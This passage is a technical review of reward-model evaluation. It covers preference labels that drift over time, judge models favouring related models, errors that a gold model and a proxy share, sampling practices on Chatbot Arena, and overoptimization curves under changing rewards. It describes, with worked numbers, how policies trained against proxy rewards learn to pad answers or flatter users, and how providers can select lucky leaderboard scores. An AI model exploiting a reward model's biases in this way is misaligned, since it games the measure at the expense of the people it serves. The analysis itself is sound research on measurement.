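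People can also revise a judgment because they have learned something. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people about a language model's answers again after they had acted on them, and suggests that ratings given on the spot can miss later changes of judgment. If advice about a presentation turns out badly, the user may reverse their choice even though they still want the same things from advice. In that case the first label was wrong from the start, and relabelling would correct the error but would not be evidence that the user's preferences had drifted.

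### Nobody has measured q for a reward benchmark

No one appears to have published a study that relabels an existing reward benchmark to test how many labels people would now reverse. The share q is therefore unmeasured, and the 10% used above is only an illustration.

The closest published check is in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which came out about a year after RewardBench. The researchers sampled 50 of the RewardBench items that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, and had three doctoral students in language processing judge each one. They report 98% agreement, but with only 50 items, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 11%.

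But the sample contains only labels that strong reward models disagreed with. If some labels are outdated and the models still agree with them, because both reflect the tastes of 2023, the sample excludes those pairs. In the second formula, the check therefore gives information about c and almost none about q. If c is close to zero and q is not, the models' real accuracy is lower than their scores by nearly q.

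Several other studies replace labels without asking people again. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on all the original human labels in two datasets, reverses the labels that don't match the model's predictions (25% in Anthropic-HH and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries), and treats the result as the truth. Because the model learned from the original labels, it can identify choices that were unusual at the time but not what people want now.

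*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares labels derived from four different language-model judges. The direction of preference stayed the same for 91.7% of pairs and reversed for only 1.2%. The comparison varied the judge but not the date, and the agreement may partly reflect what language models have in common.

Human judges disagree more, even about new labels. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, the developers had people recheck 5% of the pairs without seeing the labels, and agreement was around 80%. Since 5% is only about 67 pairs, a later recheck of the same size could easily find 75% agreement by chance alone.

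For factual benchmarks, by contrast, researchers can look up the current answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) does this for time-sensitive questions in five popular tests of factual knowledge. Its measure of how far the stored answers have drifted from current facts ranges from 24% to 64%. It also counts how often a language model loses a point for an up-to-date answer because the stored answer is old. A reward model likewise loses the point when it disagrees with an outdated preference label, but researchers have no reference work for looking up current preferences.

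How a benchmark sets its labels gives some idea of how large q could plausibly be. In RewardBench 2, a change in norms could most easily reverse the labels of the 450 Safety prompts, out of 1,865 prompts in total. About 41% of those safety labels would have to reverse to make 10% of the whole benchmark outdated, which seems unlikely because Malik and colleagues left out the most disputed categories. Nothing similar limits q for the human votes in PPE, because they all depend on taste.

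### Dating, relabelling and re-anchoring

The easiest remedy is to store the date with each label. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) studies 12 datasets with dated items and shows why dates are useful. On the tasks it examines most closely, older results predict a model's future performance less well, and pooling them with recent results can reverse the ranking of two models. The finding is about models' performance rather than judges' preferences, but the same test would work for labels. With dates, a benchmark's users could check whether a reward model trained on recent preferences does worse mainly on the oldest labels. Recording the instructions and the annotator's identifier would also help, because organizers could later put the same question to the same people.

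Organizers can't tell from dates which labels have reversed. To find out, they need to relabel a random sample of pairs, including pairs on which every reward model agrees with the stored label. If the old and new verdicts are both reliable, 400 pairs are enough to estimate a reversal rate q of 10% to within about 3 percentage points.

Single votes are not very reliable. If 77% of judges prefer the warm answer, two judges chosen at random will disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), even when preferences haven't changed. If the majority reverses, so that 77% now prefer the blunt answer, a new vote will differ from the old one 65% of the time. In a benchmark where every pair is this contested, a reversal of the majority on 10% of pairs (q = 10%) would raise the rate of changed labels only from 35% to 38%. Detecting that increase reliably would take roughly 2,000 pairs, even if the organizers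 knew the 35% exactly.

Panels reduce the problem. With nine judges per pair, the panel's majority would differ from the majority of all judges only about 3.5% of the time, and two panels would disagree on about 7% of unchanged pairs. Organizers can't add panels to labels that store one vote from 2023, but they can collect panel votes now, have some of the pairs judged again within a week to measure the noise, and have the rest judged again after a year.

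Yeh and colleagues propose regularly collecting preferences on a fixed set of prompts, with more effort on the values that change fastest. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the answers fixed too, since a fixed model still receives new prompts. They would also ask separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable, so that a rising threshold for acceptability doesn't interfere with the preference.

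Absolute ratings allow an easier correction, called re-anchoring. Suppose "both are bad" votes on one model's comparisons rise by 8 points in six months. If they also rise by 7 points on comparisons between other frozen models, only the remaining 1 point could reflect a change in this model. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before the correction, 17 seemed to be getting significantly worse, with an average trend of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated each month's shift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that shift. The average trend fell to 0.19, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

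Re-anchoring works because the rise in standards was shared across models. It can't repair a frozen label set in which preferences have reversed on only some pairs, because subtracting an average shift would leave every outdated label unchanged.

After a benchmark is relabelled, a score of 88% on the 2026 labels can't be compared with 88% on the 2024 labels, and a published accuracy figure can't be converted from one set to the other. This problem is much smaller if organizers have kept each reward model's scores for every pair. Those scores don't depend on the labels, so organizers can recalculate the accuracy of old models on new labels without running the models again. If they also replace the prompts and answers, as in RewardBench 2, they have to run every old model again, and the 20-point drop between the two versions could easily hide a change of a few points caused by shifting preferences.

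Old answer pairs become less useful as models improve, even if they are relabelled. If judges in 2026 find both answers from a 2023 chatbot unacceptable, their choice between the two may be of little help in ranking reward models that will score much better answers.

Whether to remove drift depends on what the benchmark is for. To find out whether a reward model has improved since last year, a developer needs the same standard both times and should correct for the judges' rising demands. The developer should leave the change in when predicting whether users will be satisfied, because users who now expect more are less satisfied. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both a current measure and a corrected one.

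Whether a pairwise label needs replacing depends on what it is meant to record. If a safety label records what a company's policy required in 2024, it remains correct for testing compliance with that policy, even if most people would now prefer the other answer. If it is meant to record what people consider appropriate, it needs replacing when new judges disagree with it because opinions have changed, but not when they disagree because they are tired or drawn from a different panel.

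## When labels come from the models under comparison

A preference label can be biased from the start if the models under comparison helped produce it. For example, GPT-4o helped set the labels in RewardBench 2 and wrote some of the answers. It had also chosen the preferred answers in the Tulu preference mix, a set of 270,000 comparisons on which Malik and colleagues trained many of their reward models.

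This kind of overlap can affect a test in four ways. Models related to a reward model may write the answers it scores, or judge which answer is better. In a gold-reward experiment, the gold model and the proxy may make the same mistakes. When people judge the answers, the developers of the competing models may influence which comparisons the judges see.

### Answers from a reward model's relatives

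Language models used as judges tend to favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues that documented it, and look for an equivalent in reward models, which don't write answers but are built on language models that do.

The team had eight language models answer the same 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen then scored the answers. Because the reward models use different scales, the team converted the scores for each prompt into a ranking from first to eighth.

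Because the eight models differ in quality, Tulu-based reward models could rank Tulu's answers highly without being biased towards them. The team therefore checked whether they ranked those answers higher than the Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did. They did, and the Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models likewise favoured answers from models related to them. The effect was statistically significant, though the paper calls it slight.

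Training data partly explains why the reward models favoured answers from related models. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference mix, which includes many answers written by Tulu, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did. But the tendency remained when the team compared only reward models with the same training data.

How much this affects accuracy depends on which models wrote the winning answers. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of every answer from a related model. This bonus makes it misjudge a pair if a related model wrote the wrong answer and the right one would have led by 0.2. It corrects the judgment if a related model wrote the right answer and that answer would have trailed by 0.2. These effects partly cancel when related models write winners and losers equally often. They don't cancel in the subset of the first RewardBench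 that compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, because GPT-4 Turbo always wrote the winner.

RewardBench 2 draws its answers from 20 models partly for this reason. However, 13 of the 20 are Llama or Qwen models or fine-tuned versions of them, so the pool is less varied than 20 unrelated models would be. The team also built all its own reward models on these two families. In the Focus domain, four of the eight models that wrote answers are derived from Llama 3.1.

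A stronger safeguard is to take all the answers to a prompt from one model, so that any bonus for that model's writing raises every score equally. RewardBench 2 already does this for precise instruction following. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues compared this method with drawing answers from several models. Neither method made the test consistently harder, and scores under the different methods correlated above 0.85. Self-preference therefore probably has little effect on the overall ranking in that domain, though reward models ranked next to each other could still change places.

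### Judges related to the models they judge

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study cases where one language model writes another's training data and the same model, or a related one, later judges the trained model's answers. The trained model may pick up the wording and formatting of the model that wrote its data, and the judge may reward that style regardless of the answer's quality.

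The team used three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each teacher, the team trained two student models, a copy of Mistral 7B and a copy of Qwen 2.5 14B, on that teacher's answers. It started from versions with no instruction training, to avoid students that had already learned from another assistant. It then compared the students in pairs on the questions from two standard tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and each teacher also served as a judge.

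Suppose the student taught by GPT-4o wins 60% of its comparisons with the student taught by Gemini when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and the 60% under its own teacher is 20% above that average. If there are no ties, the same holds for the student taught by Gemini. The team's preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' figures, here 20%. When the students are evenly matched overall, as they are here, the score equals the difference in percentage points between a student's win rates under the two judges.

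The following scores are averages over the two tests.

| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are evenly matched, a score of 27.9% means that each wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 36% when the other's is, so the choice of judge would decide which student comes out ahead.

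The score only measures differences between two judges, so a score near zero, as in the bottom row, can mean that the judges are unbiased or that they have the same bias. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate the same style, and both students have learned it, neither student gains an advantage and the score is zero. The main experiment can't show which explanation is true because it has no human verdicts, which Li and colleagues left out to avoid the noise in human labels. It also can't show whether GPT-4o or Gemini was closer to what people would have chosen.

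Further experiments make it more plausible that the judges were responding to style. The bias grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge. It was also stronger on subjective questions and when the teacher and judge were more closely related. The smallest students showed the most bias. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn only the features that recur most often, such as formatting.

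The students in this study are policies, but the same thing could happen to reward models. If GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in a reward model's training data and also labelled the benchmark, the reward model may score well because it learned GPT-4o's preferences. Some RewardBench 2 results fit this explanation. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on five versions of smaller base models, using either the Tulu mix, which GPT-4o labelled, or the Skywork data. On Factuality, where each label required GPT-4o and Claude to agree, the models trained on the Tulu mix scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher.

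But the Safety results in the same comparison are evidence against this. GPT-4o graded those answers too, yet the reward models trained on the Skywork data scored 5 to 9 points higher in all five cases. The Tulu mix may contain better examples of factual errors. The manual check of every safety label may also have removed some of GPT-4o's influence, whereas Factuality had only spot checks. Measuring how much of the advantage comes from the shared judge would require relabeling the same Factuality answers with an unrelated judge.

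### Errors that cancel out

In a gold-reward experiment, the gold model provides both the proxy's training labels and the final measure of success. Let h be how much people value an answer, s an error that the gold model and the proxy share, and e an error that only the proxy makes. Then

$$\text{gold} = h + s, \qquad \text{proxy} = h + s + e, \qquad \text{proxy} - \text{gold} = e$$

The experiment measures e but not s, which cancels out of the comparison. For the people who read the answers, the proxy's full error is s + e.

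Suppose people would rate a short, warm reply to the presentation prompt 6 out of 10 and a padded version 5. The gold model and the proxy also give the short reply 6, but both overvalue length. The gold model gives the padded version 7, and the proxy gives it 7.5. A policy optimized against the proxy learns to pad its answers. Its gold score rises from 6 to 7, so the experiment records an improvement, even though people's rating would fall from 6 to 5. The gap between proxy and gold is only 0.5, although the proxy overrates the padded reply by 2.5.

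Shared errors also distort estimates of how much of a gain is real. Suppose h has a variance of 1 across answers, s and e each have a variance of 0.25, and all three are independent and normally distributed around zero. An answer with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 3 × 1.25/1.5, or 2.5, but its expected value to people is 3 × 1/1.5, or 2. Judged by the gold score, a sixth of the proxy score would be error, but the true share is a third.

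Models built from the same base model may share errors. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model, the proxies and the policies were all based on GPT-3, so any error from its pretraining could affect all of them. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies. The answers also come from a Qwen3 model, so if a Qwen3 proxy scores them wrongly in a way that the Llama-based model does not, the error appears as a difference between the proxy and gold scores.

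A proxy can still learn the gold model's errors when the two models come from separate lineages. If the Llama-based gold model gives padded answers higher scores, padded answers win more of the training comparisons, and a Qwen3 proxy learns to score them higher too. The better the proxy learns from its labels, the more completely it reproduces the gold model's errors. A larger proxy or more training comparisons would shrink e but leave s unchanged.

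An accuracy test has the same weakness. If a language model labelled the padded answer in a pair as the better one, and the reward model also scores it higher, the test counts the pair as a success. Human labels would help only if people don't also prefer padded answers.

### Features that models reward more than people do

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such differences between models and people for five features common in text from language models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. Ordinary answers would be hard to compare, because a longer answer may also contain more information. The team therefore had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both would carry any side effects of rewriting.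 For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

The team tested four reward models, two built on Google's Gemma and two on Meta's Llama, all trained on the Skywork data. It also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, the rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did.

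Noise among the human judges probably accounts for part of the 39.4%. Where people split 60 to 40, two panels of three judges would disagree on about 46% of pairs. This noise matters most for flattery, where people were split almost evenly. The reward models scored flattering answers higher about as often as people chose them, but still conflicted with the majority on roughly 40% of pairs.

The direction of the differences is stronger evidence. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was, on average, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. In the pairs that isolated these features, people tended slightly to choose the version with less of the feature, while the reward model tended to choose the one with more.

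The training labels seem to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Reward models can turn a small imbalance like this into a rule, because a feature that is easy to detect helps them predict many labels. The two base models come from different companies, so a popular dataset can spread this sort of error across lineages.

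Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which they had added one of the features to the losing answer. The average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it fell most for vagueness and jargon. The rate rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the reward models had chosen the exaggerated version no more often than people did. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed both the original fault and the improvement.

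Experimenters could use the same method to check a gold model before an experiment. If the gold model picks the padded version of an answer much more often than people do, a rising gold score may partly reflect padding.

### Who decides which comparisons people see

Human votes avoid the problem of biased model judges, but someone still has to choose which models people compare, and on Chatbot Arena the site does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how the site chose them, using records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers.

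Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their open models seemed to appear less often than closed ones. They contacted the organizers in November 2024 and learned that some providers were testing several versions of a model privately. In December the organizers published a policy committing to a consistent sampling rate. Singh and colleagues believe their questions partly prompted the policy, but say that differences in sampling continued.

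They found that a few providers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had tested many private versions of their models. Meta had 27 on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. Providers did not have to publish every score, so they could release the version that had done best.

Part of the gain from picking the best version is luck, as it is when choosing the best of many reward models on a benchmark. If each score has a standard error of 5 rating points, the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions will look about 10 points better than it is. The organizers could remove the lucky part by counting only votes cast after the choice. The gain from any real differences between the versions would remain, because the provider would have picked the one that Arena's visitors like most. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the visitors' tastes match those of the model's intended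 users. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release.

Providers also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the providers of 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, which develops Tulu.

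To test whether such data helps, the team trained models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The questions in Arena-Hard come from the site, so the result shows how much a model can gain on a test by training on data from the same source. It doesn't show that visitors would have liked the answers twice as often, because a language model judges them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

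When reward models are tested on Arena votes, as in the human-preference half of PPE, their measured accuracy depends on the mix of comparisons. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of votes on comparisons that involve one developer's models and 60% of votes on the others. Its overall accuracy is 62% if the first kind makes up 20% of the set and 64% if it makes up 40%, although neither the reward model nor any voter has changed. PPE limits this effect by using votes on a fixed group of 20 models, but those votes still depend on which comparisons the site offered.

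Models also left the site at different times. Singh and colleagues count 205 of the 243 public models as silently removed, while the official list of retired models has only 47. Of the silently removed models, 64% were open. A removed model keeps a rating based on the prompts and opponents it faced before removal. This can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model used to compute the ratings, which gives each model one strength for the whole period.

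Small rating differences can also depend on few votes. A 5-point lead over another model means winning about 50.7% of votes between the two instead of 50%. If a model's rating is based on 10,000 votes, switching about 72 of them would erase the lead, provided the other ratings stayed the same. Someone who could recognize a model's answers despite the anonymity could therefore move it past a close rival with few votes.

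These findings cast less doubt on the evidence that Arena's visitors became harder to please. Chen and colleagues tracked verdicts on the same pairs of frozen models, so neither private versions nor a change in how often a pair appeared could have caused the trend by itself.

Singh and colleagues want the organizers to publish every score permanently, cap the number of private versions (at three per provider at a time, for example), announce all removals, and ensure that removals affect open and closed models equally. They also recommend returning to a sampling rule the organizers had proposed, which favours pairs whose relative strength is still uncertain. These changes would make it harder to select lucky scores and would spread the data more evenly, but developers could still train on the votes they receive.

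### How far the remedies go

The most common remedy for a biased judge is to add a second one from another family. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If two judges each choose the wrong answer in 10% of pairs, independently of each other, they are both wrong in only 1%. Among the pairs on which they agree, about 1.2% of the labels are then wrong. But if their mistakes overlap so that both are wrong in 6% of pairs, that figure rises to 6.5%. The Factuality labels in RewardBench 2 rely on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so this filter doesn't remove any errors the two models share.

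Several judges seem to share a bias toward flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges from three developers chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A majority vote could make this bias worse. If three judges each choose the flattering version in 80% of pairs, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority will choose it in about 90%.

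Another option is to exclude related models, so that no judge assesses models trained on its outputs and no reward model scores answers from its own family. This removes the most direct forms of self-preference and preference leakage, but organizers often don't know which models are related. Li and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose their training data, and a model may have been trained on GPT-4o's answers even if its name doesn't indicate it. Strict exclusion would also leave few models. Without the Llama and Qwen families, RewardBench 2's pool would shrink from 20 models to seven, three of them based on Mistral.

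Organizers can keep the related models if they record which model wrote each answer. They can compare a reward model's accuracy on pairs where a related model wrote the winning answer with its accuracy on pairs where a related model wrote the losing one. If it is right on 85% of the first group and 75% of the second, while unrelated reward models do equally well on both, self-preference is the likely reason. This check would also work for frozen benchmarks, without new labels. It can't detect a style that reward models from every family overrate, because the unrelated models would show the same difference.

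Human checks can detect such a style if people don't share the judge's preference for it, but a random sample may contain too few relevant pairs. If the two answers differ clearly in flattery in only 5% of a benchmark's pairs, a check of 100 random pairs would include about five of them. Even if the judge had mislabeled four of those, the checkers would find only four errors in 100, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement. Choosing pairs that differ in a suspected feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is more efficient, but it reveals only the biases the checkers thought to look for.

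Human labels can't correct a bias that people share with the models. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so their labels would favor list formatting even where it makes an answer no more useful. Such labels accurately record what people chose, but they may be a poor guide to which answers help people most. Months of using assistants that write in lists may also have influenced those choices.

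Checkable labels avoid this problem. If a test asks for working code, a padded answer that fails to run loses even if judges like it. Similarly, a reward model that overrates formatting loses points on RM-Bench even if most people overrate it too.

Even when labels can be checked, models can still affect a test through the choice of items. In RewardBench 2, for example, mathematics questions that every model in the pool answers correctly are dropped because they supply no wrong answers. A reward model built on a member of the pool may give the remaining wrong answers especially high scores, because related models make those mistakes. Questions of taste, such as whether a warm reply is better than a blunt one, also have no checkable labels.

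## Overoptimization tests when the gold reward changes

An error that the gold model and the proxy share distorts an overoptimization curve from the start, while preference drift makes the curve misleading later. A developer might train a proxy, use the gold curve to decide how far to optimize, and release the policy. People's preferences might then change for reasons unrelated to the policy. The gold model would still give every answer its old score, so repeating the experiment would produce the same curve.

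### The old curve under a new reward

The following illustration rests on stipulated assumptions, and none of its numbers come from data. It uses the best-of-n curve from the earlier example, R = d(1 − 0.2d), and assumes the developer has stopped at the peak, where d = 2.5 and the gain is 1.25.

Suppose first that the new reward keeps 90% of the old gain and is otherwise unrelated to the old reward and to the proxy. The unrelated part averages out because choosing answers by proxy score favours neither its high nor its low values. The curve becomes 0.9d(1 − 0.2d). Its peak stays at d = 2.5, but the height of the peak falls from 1.25 to 1.125.

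This might look worse in an accuracy test than it is. If both rewards are normally distributed with the same variance, keeping 90% of the gain means they have a correlation of 0.9. They would then put about 86% of random answer pairs in the same order, so about 14% of the old labels would be outdated. But the developer loses only a tenth of the gain and has no reason to stop optimizing at a different point.

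Now suppose that people have also tired of a feature the policy exploits, such as opening every reply with sympathy. Assume that the policy uses the feature more in proportion to d, and that this now costs 0.2 per unit of d. The new curve is

$$R_{\text{new}}(d) = 0.9\,d(1 - 0.2d) - 0.2d = 0.7d - 0.18d^2$$

| True reward after the change | Best d | Best n | Gain at best d | Gain at d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
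| Unchanged | 2.50 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Keeps 90% of the old gain | 2.50 | about 1,400 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Keeps 90%, and people dislike the exploited feature | 1.94 | about 120 | 0.68 | 0.625 |

More generally, if the new reward keeps a share ρ of the old gain and the exploited feature costs c per unit of d, the best distance is

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha - c/\rho}{2\beta}$$

When c = 0, the share ρ drops out, so a uniform loss does not move the peak. If people now like the feature more, c is negative, and a developer who relies on the old curve will stop too early.

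Stopping at the old best distance does little harm in this example. Moving from d = 2.5 to 1.94 recovers less than 0.06 of gain, whereas the change in preferences halved the gain at d = 2.5, from 1.25 to 0.625. The harm is greater with PPO because it moves the policy further. With the invented PPO coefficients used earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.2), the gain originally peaks at 1.48, at d = 7.4. After the same two changes, it peaks at only 0.44, at d = 2.4, and a policy that stops at d = 7.4 has a gain of −0.15, which is worse than no optimization.

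The shift in the peak depends on the assumption that the reduction in gold reward grows in proportion to d. If the policy picked up its sympathetic openings early and then stopped adding to them, the reduction would be roughly constant from then on, and the curve would drop by that amount without its peak moving. A fixed-gold experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it measures neither ρ nor c.

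### Repeated rounds with different rewards

The obvious response to a changing reward is to collect new labels. The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for k rounds of labelling predicts a benefit of βd log k, assuming that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. The first assumption fails when each round's labels reflect a different reward. Proxies should be judged by the final reward, and a proxy from an early round learned older preferences, so its α is lower by that measure.

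In the invented PPO example, four rounds covering a total distance of 7.4 gain 0.88 each, or 3.53 altogether. Suppose the reward changes after each of the first three rounds, and each change preserves 90% of earlier gains. By the end, the first round's gain has shrunk from 0.88 to 0.64, and the total is 3.03. The gain from a single long round before all three changes would have fallen from 1.48 to 1.08. The formula therefore overstates the gain from repeated labelling, but the ratio of the four-round gain to the single-round gain rises from 2.4 to 2.8.

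The policy's final d may also be smaller than the sum of the distances it moved in each round. If people tire of an exploited feature halfway through, later rounds will train the policy to drop it, which moves the policy back towards its starting point.

Drift also undermines a practical recommendation from the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, who got the best results by pooling the labels from all rounds. Their gold model never changed, so the oldest labels were as correct as the newest. If the preference for sympathetic openings reversed just before the fourth of four equal rounds, three quarters of the pooled labels on that point would be outdated, and the new proxy would keep rewarding such openings. Training only on the latest round avoids this but discards three quarters of the data, most of which may still be correct.

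Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, either by averaging their scores or by using the lowest score. Averaging would similarly preserve old tastes. Using the lowest score would favour answers to which no reward model in the series gave a low score. This is cautious, but it could rule out what people have only recently come to want.

### Labels that depend on their date

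No known published study repeats the gold-model design with a gold model that changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and Wolf and colleagues both reuse the design with one gold model throughout. Several experiments deliberately change the true preferences, but they do not measure an overoptimization curve.

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) use training labels whose underlying preferences change over time. Each label has a time step from 1 to 100. Their method, non-stationary DPO, is ordinary DPO with less weight on older labels. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in several of the tests, a label from step 51 gets 8% of the weight of one from step 100.

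The synthetic test used a simulated judge whose preferences were defined by eight numbers. These stayed constant for 33 steps, shifted gradually over the next 33, and then settled at values unrelated to the original ones. Ordinary DPO did worst. Discounted DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for any discount factor between 0.5 and 0.97.

For the tests with Llama 2, the team created drift in three ways:

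- Survey answers on global issues began with the opinions of people in the United States and moved gradually to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- PairRM, a public reward model, labelled the early pairs, and ArmoRM labelled everything from step 51, 66 or 81 onwards.
- The labels favoured the more helpful answer at first and the safer one later, changing either suddenly or gradually.

The team graded every result on the preferences of step 101, after the change. Discounting gained up to 20 points of accuracy over ordinary DPO when the change was sudden and recent, and about 10 points when it was gradual. Putting each label's date in the prompt hardly helped.

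Discounting is so useful after a recent change because it reduces the weight of the old labels. If ArmoRM takes over at step 81, PairRM has produced 80% of the labels, and ordinary DPO mostly learns PairRM's preferences. A discount factor of 0.95 lowers the old labels' share of the weight to 35%. But when the two reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of the pairs, ordinary DPO did just as well. Since 70% is a very high rate of disagreement, these tests support discounting only for extreme drift, though it did no harm when preferences stayed the same.

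Son and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their method can fall short of the best possible policy, assuming a simple class of policies and a known limit on the total drift. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. When preferences are stable, standard methods need four times as many labels to halve their bound.

These results don't show how drift affects a stopping point. Accuracy here means that training raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than the other answer's. The trained policies didn't write any answers in these tests, so the tests can't show whether further optimization would have made their answers worse.

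### Users whose ratings turn upside down

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) come closer to optimization, because their system chooses answers and is scored by a person's ratings of them. They took ratings by 1,500 people from PRISM and trained a small reward model on half of each person's data. The model then chose one of four stored answers to each prompt and received only the rating of the answer it chose.

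Between training and use, the researchers inverted the ratings of 25%, 50% or 75% of users, so that each of these users now rated their former least favourite answer highest. When 75% of users had changed, a reward model that never updated earned an average rating of 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.537 earned by choosing at random.

Updating on new ratings helped, but a model that always picks the answer it currently rates highest collects no ratings of the alternatives. PEARL, the researchers' method, tracks how uncertain the model is about different kinds of answer. When a rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, PEARL raises the uncertainty for similar cases and tries other answers in them. With half of the users inverted, PEARL earned 0.641, compared with 0.601 for a model that updated without exploring.

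That four-point advantage appeared only after ten passes through the same interactions. After one pass, the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant, and with 25% of users inverted, the model that didn't explore was ahead by 1.3 points. PEARL had a clear early lead of 4.7 points only when 75% of users had changed. Real users won't react to the same prompts ten times, so the one-pass results are the better guide to deployment.

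The problem of not exploring is clearer in a smaller simulation, in which ten simulated users reversed all their preferences among ten fixed candidates. The model that updated without exploring received new feedback only on answers it already rated highly. It kept choosing those answers and earned 0.711, less than the 0.776 from random choice, while PEARL earned 0.848.

### Life events that change what a user wants

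In both of those studies, the changed preferences appear directly in labels or ratings. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer a change that the user never states. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. Later conversations mention the new job but not necessarily the new preference.

The benchmark has 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations averaging about 4,300 turns. A life event has a 15% chance of changing a group of two to five related preferences. For each of 4,245 questions, the model reads the history and picks the best of five answers for the user as they are now, so it acts as a reward model for one person. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference.

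All 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and all chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that had been answered incorrectly in each of five other test runs without the history.

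The changes themselves caused only a small part of the difficulty, since the models also did poorly on preferences that had stayed the same. On average, accuracy was 2.7 points lower on changed preferences, and the outdated option made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if mistakes were evenly spread.

In a follow-up with newer models, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. This suggests that the models had trouble inferring from a life event what the user would now want, and that finding the right passage was not the main obstacle.

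People seem to find that inference easier, though their version of the task was simpler. In a check of 60 items, three annotators saw the user's old preference and the conversation about the event, then chose among five possible preferences. The majority picked the intended one for 86.7% of the items.

### Whether simulated drift returns only what its designer put in

A sceptic could say that such experiments are circular. The designer decides how preferences change, and the results then reflect that decision.

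Some of the results in PEARL appear to follow from the arithmetic of inverting users' preferences. Without any inversion, the model that never updates earned 0.110 more than random choice. If it is right about the unchanged users and equally wrong about the inverted ones, its advantage with a share f of users inverted should be 0.110 × (1 − 2f). That predicts ratings of about 0.603, 0.542 and 0.482 for the three levels of drift, and the reported ratings are 0.604, 0.541 and 0.480. The experiment therefore reveals very little about how outdated a real reward model would become.

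The inversion is also more extreme than the drift the paper describes. The paper's motivating example is a user who changes their mind about long answers but still values accuracy. Inverting a user's ratings reverses all their preferences at once, so a user who preferred true answers to false ones would now prefer the false ones.

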